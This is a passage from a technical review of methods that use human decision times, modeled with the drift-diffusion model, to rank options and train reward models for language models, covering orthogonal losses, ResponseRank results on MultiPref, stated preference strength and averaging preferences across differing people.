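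Two yes-or-no answers about a snack can yield only two yeses, one of each, or two noes. Several snacks will probably tie for the top score, and a method that uses only choices cannot rank them. Decision times usually break these ties, and do so more reliably than chance. The resulting ranking is still unreliable, because the standard error of the ratio after two answers is about 1 at a drift of 2.

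An alternative, which Li and colleagues tested, is to keep the choice-only estimator and ask more close questions. This design can only approximately identify close questions, using the previous phase's estimates, and fewer of them fit into the time budget because they take longer to answer.

### Simulated answers from three datasets

Li and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial problems with ten options and five features. Each method received 50 answers, regardless of how long they took. As preferences became stronger, the choice-only method at first found the best option more often, because the options were further apart, but then did worse, because nearly all the answers became predictable. Asking about more closely matched options helped at moderate strengths, although in this comparison the researchers gave that design the true weights, which no real system would have.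 The method that used decision times did better than both, especially when preferences were strong.

They then turned to three datasets of real choices.

| Dataset | People | What they chose between | Mean boundary | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Krajbich (2018) | 42 | Two gambles, each an even chance of one of two foods | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Clithero (2018) | 31 | A snack and a fixed reference snack | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
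| Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) | 39 | Two snacks | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

The researchers simulated these people's answers to the algorithm's questions. They fitted a simple diffusion model to each person's recorded choices and response times, then used it to generate new answers and response times. They ran each method 300 times for each simulated person and counted how often it recommended the wrong option.

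In all three datasets, the regression on ratios made fewer mistakes than the choice-only method when both selected questions the same way. Favoring close questions made the choice-only method worse. Li and colleagues also tried regressions on the log-odds, which is the first step of the EZ method, and on the square-root formula from Chiong and colleagues. Neither performed as consistently well as the regression on ratios. Both depend on log-odds, so with a few answers per question they rely heavily on the correction for unanimous choices. Li and colleagues did not test the rest of the EZ method, which uses the variance of response times.

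Not knowing the non-decision time hardly changed the results. In Clithero's snack data, this is because people compared every snack with the same reference, so leftover non-decision time shrinks the ratios without changing their order.

The simulations show that the method would work well if people followed the simple diffusion model. They can't show how well it works on real people, because the simulated times contain exactly the information that the estimator assumes. In the 2010 snack study described earlier, a model with a falling boundary fitted most people better than the simple model, and people's choices depended on where they looked. The simulations leave out both effects, along with lapses of attention. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies.

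For the two snack datasets, they also simulated the same people to decide how many options each method should drop per phase. A system serving a new customer would have to set this number in advance.

Researchers could run a more demanding test without a new experiment. Clithero's participants answered each snack question ten times, so the algorithm could draw from those recorded answers and times instead of simulated ones. Researchers could then compare its recommendation with the choices the same people made between pairs of snacks in a separate task. Having only ten answers per question would limit the length of each run, but the data would reflect any falling boundaries, habits and distractions.

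## Training a reward model with a loss built on the diffusion model

People who label data for a reward model usually see each pair of responses only once, so each pair has one choice and one decision time, with no repeats to average. The quadratic loss of Echenique and colleagues is one way to learn from such data. Sawarni and colleagues proposed another, in which one model predicts the decision time for each pair and a second model uses those predictions to learn the rewards.

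### The simple loss

Let $X$ be a pair of items, $r(X)$ the reward of the first item minus that of the second, and $t(X)$ the mean decision time for the pair. The drift equals $r(X)$, and for now the boundary is 1. The mean choice is then $r(X)\,t(X)$, by the identity that links choice and time. This suggests training the reward model to minimize the average over all answers of

$$\big(z - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

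The mean response time $t(X)$ is unknown, so a neural network has to predict it from features the items share with items in other pairs. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, its best value for a pair is the mean choice divided by the predicted time. Any error in the predicted time therefore carries over to the reward. At a drift of 2, the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the network predicts 0.434, which is 10% too short, the reward is 0.964/0.434, or 2.22 instead of 2. Collecting more answers for the reward model would not correct this error unless the time predictions also improved.

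Response times are hard to predict well. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the mean time, $\tanh(r)/r$, is not a weighted sum of features even when the reward $r$ is.

### The corrected loss

Their solution adds a term to the loss:

$$\big(z - (T - t(X))\,r_0(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

Here $r_0$ is a rough first estimate of the reward, which can come from ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the choices. The difference $T - t(X)$ is how much longer the person took than predicted. If the predictions are right, these differences average to zero. If the predictions are too short, $r(X)\,t(X)$ falls short of the mean choice, and the new term makes up most of the shortfall.

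In the example, people take 0.048 longer than predicted on average. Suppose the first estimate of the reward is 1.6 instead of the true value, 2. The new term subtracts 0.048 × 1.6, or 0.077, from the mean choice. That leaves 0.887, and dividing by 0.434 gives a reward of 2.04. The error is 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the simple loss, even though the first estimate was off by 0.4.

The same loss can also be written as

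$$\big(z - T\,r_0(X) - t(X)\,[\,r(X) - r_0(X)\,]\big)^2$$

The quantity $z - T r_0(X)$ averages zero if the first estimate, $r_0$, is right. Otherwise, its average shows how far and in which direction the reward should move from $r_0$.

### Why small errors cancel

Statisticians call $t$ and $r_0$ nuisance functions because the analyst has to estimate them but only wants the reward. The corrected loss is Neyman orthogonal, which means small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on the result. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) expresses this condition as a zero first derivative with respect to the nuisance functions, so the remaining error is second-order.

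Differentiation shows this for a single pair. Let $\hat t$ be the predicted time. The slope of the average loss with respect to $r$ is $-2\hat t$ times

$$S = E[z] - (E[T] - \hat t\,)\,r_0 - r\,\hat t$$

and training looks for the $r$ that makes $S$ zero. With $r$ at its true value, the derivatives of $S$ are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_0} = -(E[T] - \hat t\,), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial \hat t} = r_0 - r$$

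The first is zero when the predicted time is right, and the second is zero when the first estimate of the reward is right. For the simple loss, $S$ is $E[z] - r\,\hat t$, and its derivative with respect to $\hat t$ is $-r$, which is zero only if the person has no preference.

Solving $S = 0$ gives the estimate exactly:

$$\hat r = r + \frac{(\hat t - E[T])\,(r_0 - r)}{\hat t}$$

The remaining error contains the product of the two nuisance errors, so it disappears if either of them is zero. The table continues the example, with a true reward of 2 and a first estimate of 1.6.

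| Error in predicted time | Reward from the simple loss | Reward from the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too short | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| 10% too short | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% too long | 1.82 | 1.96 |
| 20% too long | 1.67 | 1.93 |

A bad first estimate can make the correction harmful. Setting $r_0$ to zero reduces the corrected loss to the simple one, so the correction helps only if $r_0$ lies between zero and twice the true reward. A first estimate trained on choices alone can easily overshoot that range when preferences are strong, since unanimous choices push it toward infinity. For example, if the true reward is 2, the first estimate is 5, and the predicted time is 10% too short, the corrected loss gives 1.67, while the simple loss gives 2.22, which is closer. The theory of Sawarni and colleagues assumes the rewards stay below a fixed bound. In practice, an analyst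 should cap or shrink the first estimate.

### Training in two stages

The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the answers into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit $r_0$ to the choices with the usual logistic loss, and train a network to predict $T$ from the pair.
3. On the second half, keep both of these fixed and train the reward model with the corrected loss.

Splitting the data prevents the networks from fitting the noise in the answers that the reward model will learn from. If the time network were trained on those answers and memorized every recorded time, $T - t(X)$ would be zero for each answer and the correction would disappear. The loss would become $(z - r(X)\,T)^2$, and minimizing it would estimate a reward of 2 as 1.39.

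Splitting the data leaves only half the answers for training the reward model. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data into several parts and, for each part, using nuisance functions fitted to the others. Sawarni and colleagues also analyze reusing all the data in both stages, but their guarantee is weaker in that case because the errors in the nuisance functions may depend on the same noise as the final fit.

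With linear rewards and split data, the first stage can be fairly inaccurate, as long as the errors in both nuisance functions shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. At exactly that rate, halving an error takes 16 times as much data. The final estimate's error still shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The first stage can also skip the time network and calculate the predicted time as $\tanh(r_0)/r_0$. This is convenient, but training a network on recorded times is safer, because with the formula an exaggerated first estimate also makes the predicted time too short. If the true reward is 2 and the first estimate is 5, the predicted time is 0.20 and the second stage gives −2.2, which reverses the preference.

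### How much it helps with large rewards

For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues show that the variance of the choice-only estimator can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the new estimator grows only polynomially. With one feature, a reward of $w$ per unit of the feature and a difference of $x$ between the two items, the large-sample variances of the estimated $w$ are

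$$\text{choices only: } \frac{1}{n\,E[x^2(1-\tanh^2(wx))]}, \qquad \text{corrected loss: } \frac{E[x^2\,t^3]}{n\,\big(E[x^2\,t^2]\big)^2}$$

where $t$ is the mean decision time, $\tanh(wx)/(wx)$. The table shows how many untimed answers are worth as much as one timed answer in two kinds of dataset.

| Weight $w$ | Every pair differs by 1 | Differences spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
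| 4 | 186 | 8.2 |
| 8 | about 280,000 | 29 |

The advantage grows exponentially only in the first dataset, where every pair becomes lopsided as the weight rises. In the second, some pairs always stay close, and choices on those pairs are enough to estimate the weight reasonably well. Most collections of chatbot answers probably contain many close pairs, so the second column is a better guide to how much recording response times would save.

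The quadratic loss of Echenique and colleagues does even better under these assumptions, and it needs neither a predicted time nor a first estimate. When the boundary is fixed, the infinite series in the density of decision times does not depend on the drift, so it drops out of the log-likelihood and leaves the quadratic loss. Sawarni and colleagues set the likelihood aside because of this series.

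In the dataset with spread-out differences, the corrected loss needs 14% more answers than the quadratic loss at a weight of 4 and 32% more at a weight of 8. The corrected loss gives lopsided pairs too little influence because it weights each pair by the square of its mean time instead of by the mean time itself. Dividing each squared term by $t(X)$ would remove this disadvantage. Sawarni and colleagues did not test the quadratic loss, so their experiments don't show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

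### What the method assumes

Sawarni and colleagues' method assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so people can differ only in ways that $X$ records, such as a labeler's profession if the dataset includes it.

The boundary can be unknown, as long as it is the same for every answer. A second version of the loss handles this case by replacing $r_0$ with the predicted mean choice divided by the predicted time. It estimates the reward divided by the boundary, which is enough to rank items. However, if one labeler is more cautious than the others, the model will treat that labeler's preferences as weaker than they are.

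The analyst also has to subtract the non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that a small error here has only a higher-order effect on the estimated rewards, but this does not follow from orthogonality, which protects against bad predictions of the recorded times but not against errors in the times themselves. If 0.1 units of non-decision time remain in every recorded time, the time network learns to predict times that are also 0.1 too long. The difference $T - t(X)$ then still averages zero, so the new term does not correct the error. The method estimates a reward of 2 as 0.964/0.582, or 1.66. With 0.05 units left over, the estimate is 1.81. Halving the timing error nearly halves the error in the reward, whereas a second-order error would have fallen to about a quarter. This is a serious weakness for long texts, where reading time is hard to separate from decision time.

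### Three experiments with simulated answers

All three experiments compare the corrected loss with the simple loss and with logistic training on choices alone. In each one, the researchers chose the true rewards and generated choices and decision times from the diffusion model.

In the first experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of 5 or 10 features. The researchers varied the size of the weights and averaged the results over 10 random datasets at each size. The choice-only method's error grew rapidly as the weights increased, and the corrected loss was consistently the most accurate. The choice-only method had the advantage of training on the whole dataset, while the other two set part of it aside for the first stage.

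The second experiment replaced the weighted sum with randomly generated neural networks. In a variant with 2,000 training pairs, the researchers treated the boundary as unknown and varied it from 0.5 to 2.5. They measured regret, the true reward lost when the trained model picks the worse item, and the squared error of the estimated rewards.

| Boundary | Squared error: choices only | Simple loss | Corrected loss | Regret: choices only | Simple loss | Corrected loss |
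|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times reduced regret by 14 to 20% across the 11 boundaries tested, and nearly all of that reduction came from the simple loss. The correction lowered regret by at most another 6%, and at some boundaries it made no difference. It reduced squared error much more, so it matters mainly when a developer needs to know the size of the rewards, not just which item is better.

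The third experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of roughly 500,000 examples of images generated from text prompts. PickScore, an automatic model that scores how well an image suits a prompt, supplied the true rewards. The researchers used the diffusion model to simulate choices and decision times from differences in score, rather than using human ones. They used another model, CLIP, to convert the prompts and images into numbers, and trained a four-layer network to predict the rewards from those numbers. The corrected loss gave clearly lower squared error and regret than both alternatives on 10,000 new pairs.

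This experiment shows that the two-stage procedure works with realistic images and a large network, where predicting the mean time is itself hard. It provides no evidence that people's decision times reveal how strongly they prefer one image to another, because the simulation assumed that relationship. The simulation also left out distracted labelers, reading time and disagreements between people. The researchers had little choice but to simulate the times, because standard datasets for training language models do not yet record them, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes.

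### Direct preference optimization and later work

Developers usually train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well on it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which is about image generators rather than decisions, describes the reinforcement learning step as unstable and computationally demanding, partly because every update requires newly generated samples. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on preference pairs.

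It does this by treating the language model's own probabilities as rewards. If $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives to a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the model before this training, the reward difference between two responses is

$$r(X) = c\left(\ln\frac{\pi(X_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi(X_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X_2)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. If training doubles the probability of the first response and halves that of the second, the difference is $c \ln 4$, or about $1.39c$.

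Sawarni and colleagues suggest training a language model this way on choices alone, using the formula to calculate $r_0$, and then training again with the corrected loss. They list this as future work and report no experiments. Their version calculates the predicted time from $r_0$, so it would be vulnerable to the exaggerated first estimates described above.

Nobody appears to have tested the corrected loss on recorded human times yet. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (May 2026) did use some recorded human times, with a related method that relies on the same identity. The method assumes that several people with the same reward function answer each pair, and averages their choices and times before dividing, rather than predicting mean times. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, receives a few of these timed comparisons and predicts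 the preferences of a new group of people.

On Smith and Krajbich's food gambles, the transformer received 16 comparisons from a group it had not trained on. It predicted the group's other choices correctly 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without them. With four comparisons, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. Response times may not account for the whole gain, because the two versions also trained with different loss functions. The gain also may not carry over from food choices to comparisons of long texts.

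## Training a reward model on the order of response times

The diffusion-based loss treats response times as measurements, so errors in the boundary or the non-decision time carry over to the rewards. ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues published in December 2025, uses only the order of the times. It assumes that when one annotator makes several comparisons, the faster answers usually reflect stronger preferences. It doesn't require a formula for how much faster a stronger preference makes an answer.

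### From times to a ranking

The method has five steps:

1. Group comparisons made under similar conditions, such as those by the same annotator. The groups can also separate sessions, or short texts from long ones.
2. For each comparison, take the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the other one. This is the predicted strength, and it is negative if the model disagrees with the annotator.
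3. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
4. Add an imaginary item, the anchor, at the end of each list, with a fixed strength of 0.
5. Adjust the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is the item's strength.

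Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons in 5, 9 and 20 seconds, and the reward model predicts strengths of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3 for them. The probability of this ranking is

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}+e^{0.3}+1}\times\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.3}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.3}}{e^{0.3}+1} = 0.59\times0.54\times0.57\approx 0.18$$

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor's term, since $e^0 = 1$. If the annotator had been slowest on the first comparison and fastest on the third, the probability would be 0.11 × 0.24 × 0.88, or about 0.02. Training would then lower the first strength and raise the third. The Bradley–Terry model gives the three choices a probability of 0.37 in both cases, because it ignores the times.

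Without the anchor, the formula would depend only on the gaps between strengths, so strengths of −1.0, −2.0 and −2.7 would fit the ranking just as well as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3, even though negative strengths contradict all three choices.

If a group contains only one comparison, the ranking consists of that comparison and the anchor, and its probability is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

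This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data by putting each untimed comparison in its own group.

### What sorting keeps and loses

Sorting each annotator's response times separately removes two of the problems with the diffusion-based loss. If an annotator takes two extra seconds on every comparison, or twice as long as everyone else, the order of that person's times stays the same. Sorting does not remove the effect of reading time, which varies between comparisons. It also discards information, because times of 5, 6 and 60 seconds give the same ranking as times of 5, 50 and 60.

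The order of two single response times is also weak evidence of which preference is stronger. In the simple diffusion model with a boundary of 1, a decision with a drift of 2 is faster than one with a drift of 1 only about 66% of the time. For drifts of 3 and 0.5, the figure is about 82%.

The order of response times is less reliable than the Plackett–Luce model assumes. With a boundary of 1, drifts of 2 and 1 correspond to Bradley–Terry differences of 4 and 2. Under the Plackett–Luce model, two items with those strengths would appear in the right order 88% of the time. When the actual figure is 66%, training pulls the two strengths closer together than the choices imply. The scores may still rank preferences by strength correctly, but a developer should not convert them directly into choice probabilities.

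### Two checks

A new loss function might improve a reward model for reasons unrelated to response times. To test for this, Kaufmann and colleagues shuffle the response times among the comparisons, keep the choices the same, and retrain the model. If the model trained on shuffled times does as well as the original, the response times did not contribute to the improvement.

Their other check is a measure of how well a model recovers the sizes of utility differences, which they call the Pearson Distance Correlation. It takes many random pairs of items and correlates the true differences with the predicted ones, ignoring their signs:

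$$\text{Corr}\big(\,|u(X)-u(X')|,\;|\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\,\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true utility and $\hat u$ is the predicted one. A score of 1 means the predicted differences match the true ones exactly, apart from scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling every predicted utility or adding ten to each leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose three items have true utilities of 0, 1 and 4, so the differences between pairs are 1, 3 and 4. A model that predicts utilities of 0, −1 and −4 scores a perfect 1, even though it gets every choice wrong. The measure is therefore useful only alongside ordinary accuracy.

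A model that predicts 0, 1 and 2 captures the order of the items but not their spacing, yet it scores 0.76 because the first and last items are always furthest apart. A good part of a score can therefore come from getting the order right, although Kaufmann and colleagues interpret any score clearly above 0 as evidence that a model has learned about distances.

Computing the score requires the true utilities, which nobody has for real preferences. The researchers suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on all of a large dataset, then using its scores in place of the true utilities when testing methods on small parts of the data.

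### Results with simulated times

In the simulations, each item had 20 random attributes, and a randomly generated neural network served as the true utility function. Each method learned from at most 50 comparisons, divided among five simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each of three ways of generating choices and response times. In the first, neither had any noise apart from the annotators' differences in speed. In the second, choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, and times were random but shorter on average for large utility differences. In the third, a diffusion model generated both choices and times.

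The table gives the results with all 50 comparisons. Accuracy is the share of new choices that a method predicted correctly, and PDC is the Pearson Distance Correlation.

| Method | Accuracy: no noise | Bradley–Terry choices | Diffusion model | PDC: no noise | Bradley–Terry choices | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
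| ResponseRank without grouping | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Regression on the times | 64.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry method using 61 to 83% of the data. It improved accuracy the least, by 1.4 points, when the answers came from the diffusion model, the most realistic of the three processes.

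Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank much worse than Bradley–Terry. A random order puts each comparison above and below the others equally often, which pulls all the strengths toward the same value. Beating the shuffled version is therefore an easy test, and a method that uses response times should also beat Bradley–Terry.

Grouping by annotator was essential. In the paper's numerical results, the ungrouped version was 4 to 6 points less accurate than Bradley–Terry, although the discussion describes it as slightly better. The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of grouping, because it made some annotators many times slower than others. The researchers multiplied each annotator's times by the absolute value of a random number drawn from a distribution whose standard deviation was three times its mean.

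The regression method converts each response time into a utility difference with a fixed formula. When all annotators worked at the same speed and the formula was exactly right, the method was slightly more accurate than ResponseRank (83.2% against 81.5% in the data without noise). When speeds differed, its accuracy fell below that of Bradley–Terry.

The researchers also used ResponseRank to train simulated robots and a simulated car, with the true differences in reward as the measure of preference strength. Without added noise, ResponseRank led to better final performance than Bradley–Terry in three of four tasks. However, they ran each task only five times, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

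### Results with recorded times

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, judged by 227 crowdworkers. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset includes how long each judgment took. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. They repeated the training 30 times.

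They compared four ways of ordering the comparisons: by response time, stated strength, agreement among the four annotators, and at random. For response time, they grouped comparisons by annotator and text length and ranked only two comparisons at a time, because noise affects short rankings less. They tested the models on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, public benchmarks that measure whether a reward model gives better answers higher scores.

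| Order of comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Random | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Agreement | 55.6% | 80.0% |

Ordering by response time was no better than ordering at random, and on RewardBench 2 it was 5.4 points worse than ignoring the times. Ordering by stated strength added 0.6 points there, a gain that was not statistically significant. Ordering by agreement added 3.0 points and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

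The ranking loss seems to have limited overfitting, whatever order it received. On new pairs from MultiPref, training on the order of response times reached 72.4% accuracy, and training on a random order reached 72.2%. Bradley–Terry training reached 70.9% after three passes through the data, but 74.2% when the researchers stopped it after two.

### Why the times did not help

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's response times include too much besides the choice itself. During the recorded time, annotators also stated the strength of their preference, judged the answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. Someone with a strong preference and many reasons for it could easily take longer than someone who barely preferred either answer.

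They also tested whether text length was hiding the relation by comparing no grouping, grouping by annotator alone, and grouping by both annotator and length, with up to 32 length ranges. The choice of grouping made little difference. Without grouping, response time did worse than a random order on new MultiPref pairs, perhaps because hasty annotators gave poor answers that the method treated as strong preferences.

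The correlations also suggest that response time is a weak signal of preference strength. Within one annotator's work, the typical correlation between time and text length was 0.47, while the correlation between time and agreement, which the researchers used as a stand-in for true strength, was only −0.08. If the data were normally distributed, the faster of two answers by the same person would have more agreement about 52 or 53% of the time.

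Comparing only texts of similar length weakened this correlation to −0.05. Annotators agreed slightly less about long texts, so text length explained part of the correlation between response times and agreement.

These correlations may understate the link between response times and the strength of an individual's own preferences, because an annotator with a firm minority view might answer quickly on a pair that annotators disagree on. But that would not explain why training on the order of response times did no better than training on a random order.

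### Stated strength as an alternative

Asking annotators how strong a preference is takes one extra question, but deciding how a reward model should use the answer is harder. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 and tried two methods. The first required the gap between the model's scores for the two responses to exceed that number. The second multiplied the loss by it, so a "much better" judgment counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. On the original RewardBench, the first method scored 91.5, the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and the second scored 92.7.

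Both methods depend on numbers that a developer has to pick, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from the data. Its model adds noise to the difference in scores and reports a grade according to which thresholds the result crosses. For example, with thresholds at 0.5 and 2, annotators would call a pair with a difference of 1.5 "much better" 38% of the time and "slightly better" 35% of the time. Training finds the thresholds and the scores together. On new data, about 85% of predicted grades were within one level of the annotator's.

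Learning the thresholds avoids having to guess them, but a single set cannot represent people who use the words differently. ResponseRank can handle this by comparing each annotator's "clear" preferences only with the same person's "slight" ones. In MultiPref, however, slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, and a third of the comparisons had no other comparison to be ranked against. These provided only a choice and no information about strength, which may be one reason that stated strength helped so little.

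The best way to check stated strength is to see whether people repeat the judgments they call strong. In the repeated judgments from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators favored the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If all the pairs in each group were equally close and the two judgments were independent, the Bradley–Terry differences would be about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better", so a "much better" preference would be roughly twice as strong as a "slightly better" one, not three times.

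This ratio is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap in consistency runs from about −7 to 37 points. The researchers nonetheless considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for testing their models and used only 291 clear ones.

### Agreement between annotators

Agreement gave the best results on MultiPref but is the most expensive measure. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid crowdworkers $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or about 30 cents per judgment. At that rate, three judgments per pair cost about 90 cents. For the same money, a developer could collect single judgments on three times as many pairs, which Kaufmann and colleagues did not test.

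The researchers' Bradley–Terry baseline used one judgment per pair, while the agreement scores used all four, so some of the 3-point gain may come from the extra judgments. The ranking method did make good use of them. When they converted the agreement scores into probabilities for ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the gain was only 0.5 points and not significant.

The agreement scores also included stated strength, since a slight preference counted half as much as a clear one. Four slight preferences for the same answer therefore scored 0.5, as did three clear preferences for it and one clear preference against it. The result shows that combining agreement with stated strength is useful, but not how much agreement would help by itself.

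A few votes are a crude measure of preference strength. If three people have no preference between two answers and choose at random, they will all pick the same one 25% of the time. They will be unanimous 37% of the time if each has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, and 73% of the time if each has a 90% chance. De Langis and colleagues found only fair agreement among their three annotators per pair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

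Annotators can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both could have strong, stable preferences and still choose different responses, so the method would treat the pair as close.

### A fairer test of response times

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend testing response times on data from simpler tasks, such as a forced choice between two answers. De Langis and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, in which 300 participants chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and gave a reason only afterwards. The text was blurred except where participants pointed the mouse, so the researchers could record how long each person spent on each word.

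Pairs of annotators who disagreed had read the answers more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers. This is consistent with close choices taking longer, and the measure already adjusts for length, but a 7% difference is small. Some participants complained that the mouse slowed their reading, so ordinary reading might give a different result.

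Other findings suggest that total time reflects both hesitation and care. Participants reread part of the text in 54% of comparisons, most often the answer they then chose. Those who reread agreed with other annotators more often, so some of the extra time probably went into checking a decision rather than reaching it. Participants also skipped more words in the answer they rejected. If people stop reading an answer once it is clearly worse, removing all reading time would discard some evidence of preference strength.

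A direct test would be to time people's forced choices between chatbot answers, ask the same questions again, and see whether people repeat their faster choices more often than their slower ones. Konovalov and Krajbich did this with bets and delayed payments. Detecting a 15-point difference in consistency, like the one between "much better" and "slightly better" ratings, would take about 150 repeated pairs in each of the faster and slower halves, or more if a few people supplied most of them. At 30 cents per judgment, having 300 pairs judged twice would cost about $180.

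Researchers could then collect a larger dataset in the same way and use it to train ResponseRank on the real order of response times, on an order shuffled within each annotator's work, and on stated strength. Response times would be worth using if the model trained on the real order outperformed both the one trained on the shuffled order and a Bradley–Terry model. Even if training on stated strength worked better, response times could be useful for datasets that don't include it.

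## Estimating average preferences when people differ

Suppose many people each compare the same two options once, and nobody records who gave which answer. Most slightly prefer the second option, but a minority strongly prefers the first. Everyone has a boundary of 1.

| Share of people | Drift | Mean choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.5 | −0.46 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
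| Everyone | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.79 |

The average drift is 0.25 in favor of the first option, but 52% of people choose the second. A reward model trained on these choices would score the second option higher, no matter how many people answered. The minority already picks the first option 98% of the time, so doubling the strength of their preference would barely change their choices.

Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives −0.04, which also has the wrong sign. With a boundary of 1, each person's mean choice equals their drift multiplied by their mean decision time, so the pooled ratio is an average of the drifts weighted by mean decision time. People with the weak preference take almost twice as long, so each of them counts almost twice as much. The quadratic loss of Echenique and colleagues has the same problem, because the prediction that minimizes it for a question is this ratio.

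A better analysis of the choices would not help, because the choices would look the same if everyone had a drift of −0.03, and the average preference would then favor the other option. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility this can lose when each person makes one comparison. If the largest possible utility difference makes a person choose the better option 99.3% of the time, any method that uses only choices will, for some population, achieve at most about 39% of the best possible average utility. They also show that standard reward-model training ranks responses by how often they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit the pooled choices even if it fits every individual.

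Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that if people differ symmetrically, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility, so choices alone are enough to identify it. They train the reward model to agree with as many choices as possible, instead of matching choice frequencies. In simulations of people modeled on real users, this cut disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8% of comparisons. In the example above, people don't differ symmetrically, so this method would also pick the wrong option.

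### Weighting each choice by its time

Decision times can distinguish the two populations. People take 0.79 units on average in the mixed population, but would take about 1 unit if everyone were nearly indifferent. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan use this difference to estimate the average drift. They multiply each choice $z$ by a weight $w(T)$ that depends on its decision time, then average the results.

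The weight has to make the expected value of $z\,w(T)$ equal the person's drift, whatever that drift is. Since choice and time are independent for one person answering one question, this requires

$$\tanh(av)\,E[w(T)] = v \qquad\text{or}\qquad E[w(T)] = \frac{v}{\tanh(av)} = \frac{a}{E[T]}$$

The average weight must therefore equal the boundary divided by the person's mean decision time. Using $a/T$ as the weight would give too high an average, because of the large ratios that very fast answers produce. The researchers prove that only one smooth function has the right average for every drift:

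$$w(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\left(c_k^2/t - 1\right)e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}(-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)a$$

For times up to about half of $a^2$, this is almost exactly $a/t - 1/a$, the simple ratio minus a correction. With a boundary of 1, the weights are:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
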